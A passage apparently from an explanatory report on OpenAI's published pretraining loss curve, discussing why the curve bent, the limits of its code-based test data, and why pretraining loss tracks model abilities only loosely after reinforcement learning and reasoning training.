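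So the starting rate matters a lot, and there are reasons to think it was low. In a comment on the analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is established. If gw is right, the bend is a period of catching up, and the curve should flatten again afterward. The explanation also doesn't require the frequencies of skills to change, since better methods could let a model learn more skills with the same computation.

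The data also have limits. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the curve describes code rather than language in general. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. L_min is unknown, so the curve doesn't show what share of the remaining loss each model removed.

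The same data also weaken the link between loss and ability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. The gains of that period came mostly from later training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. A loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found can therefore describe when base models acquire an ability, but not what they can do after further training.

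Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which the loss curve bent but the curves for two general indices of model ability, ECI and MCI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The loss measures each prediction separately, whereas a model can write thousands of tokens before answering a hard question.

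Even where loss and ability move together, the theories do not link specific loss values to specific abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The quantization model could not have predicted this, because it ranks skills by frequency without identifying them.
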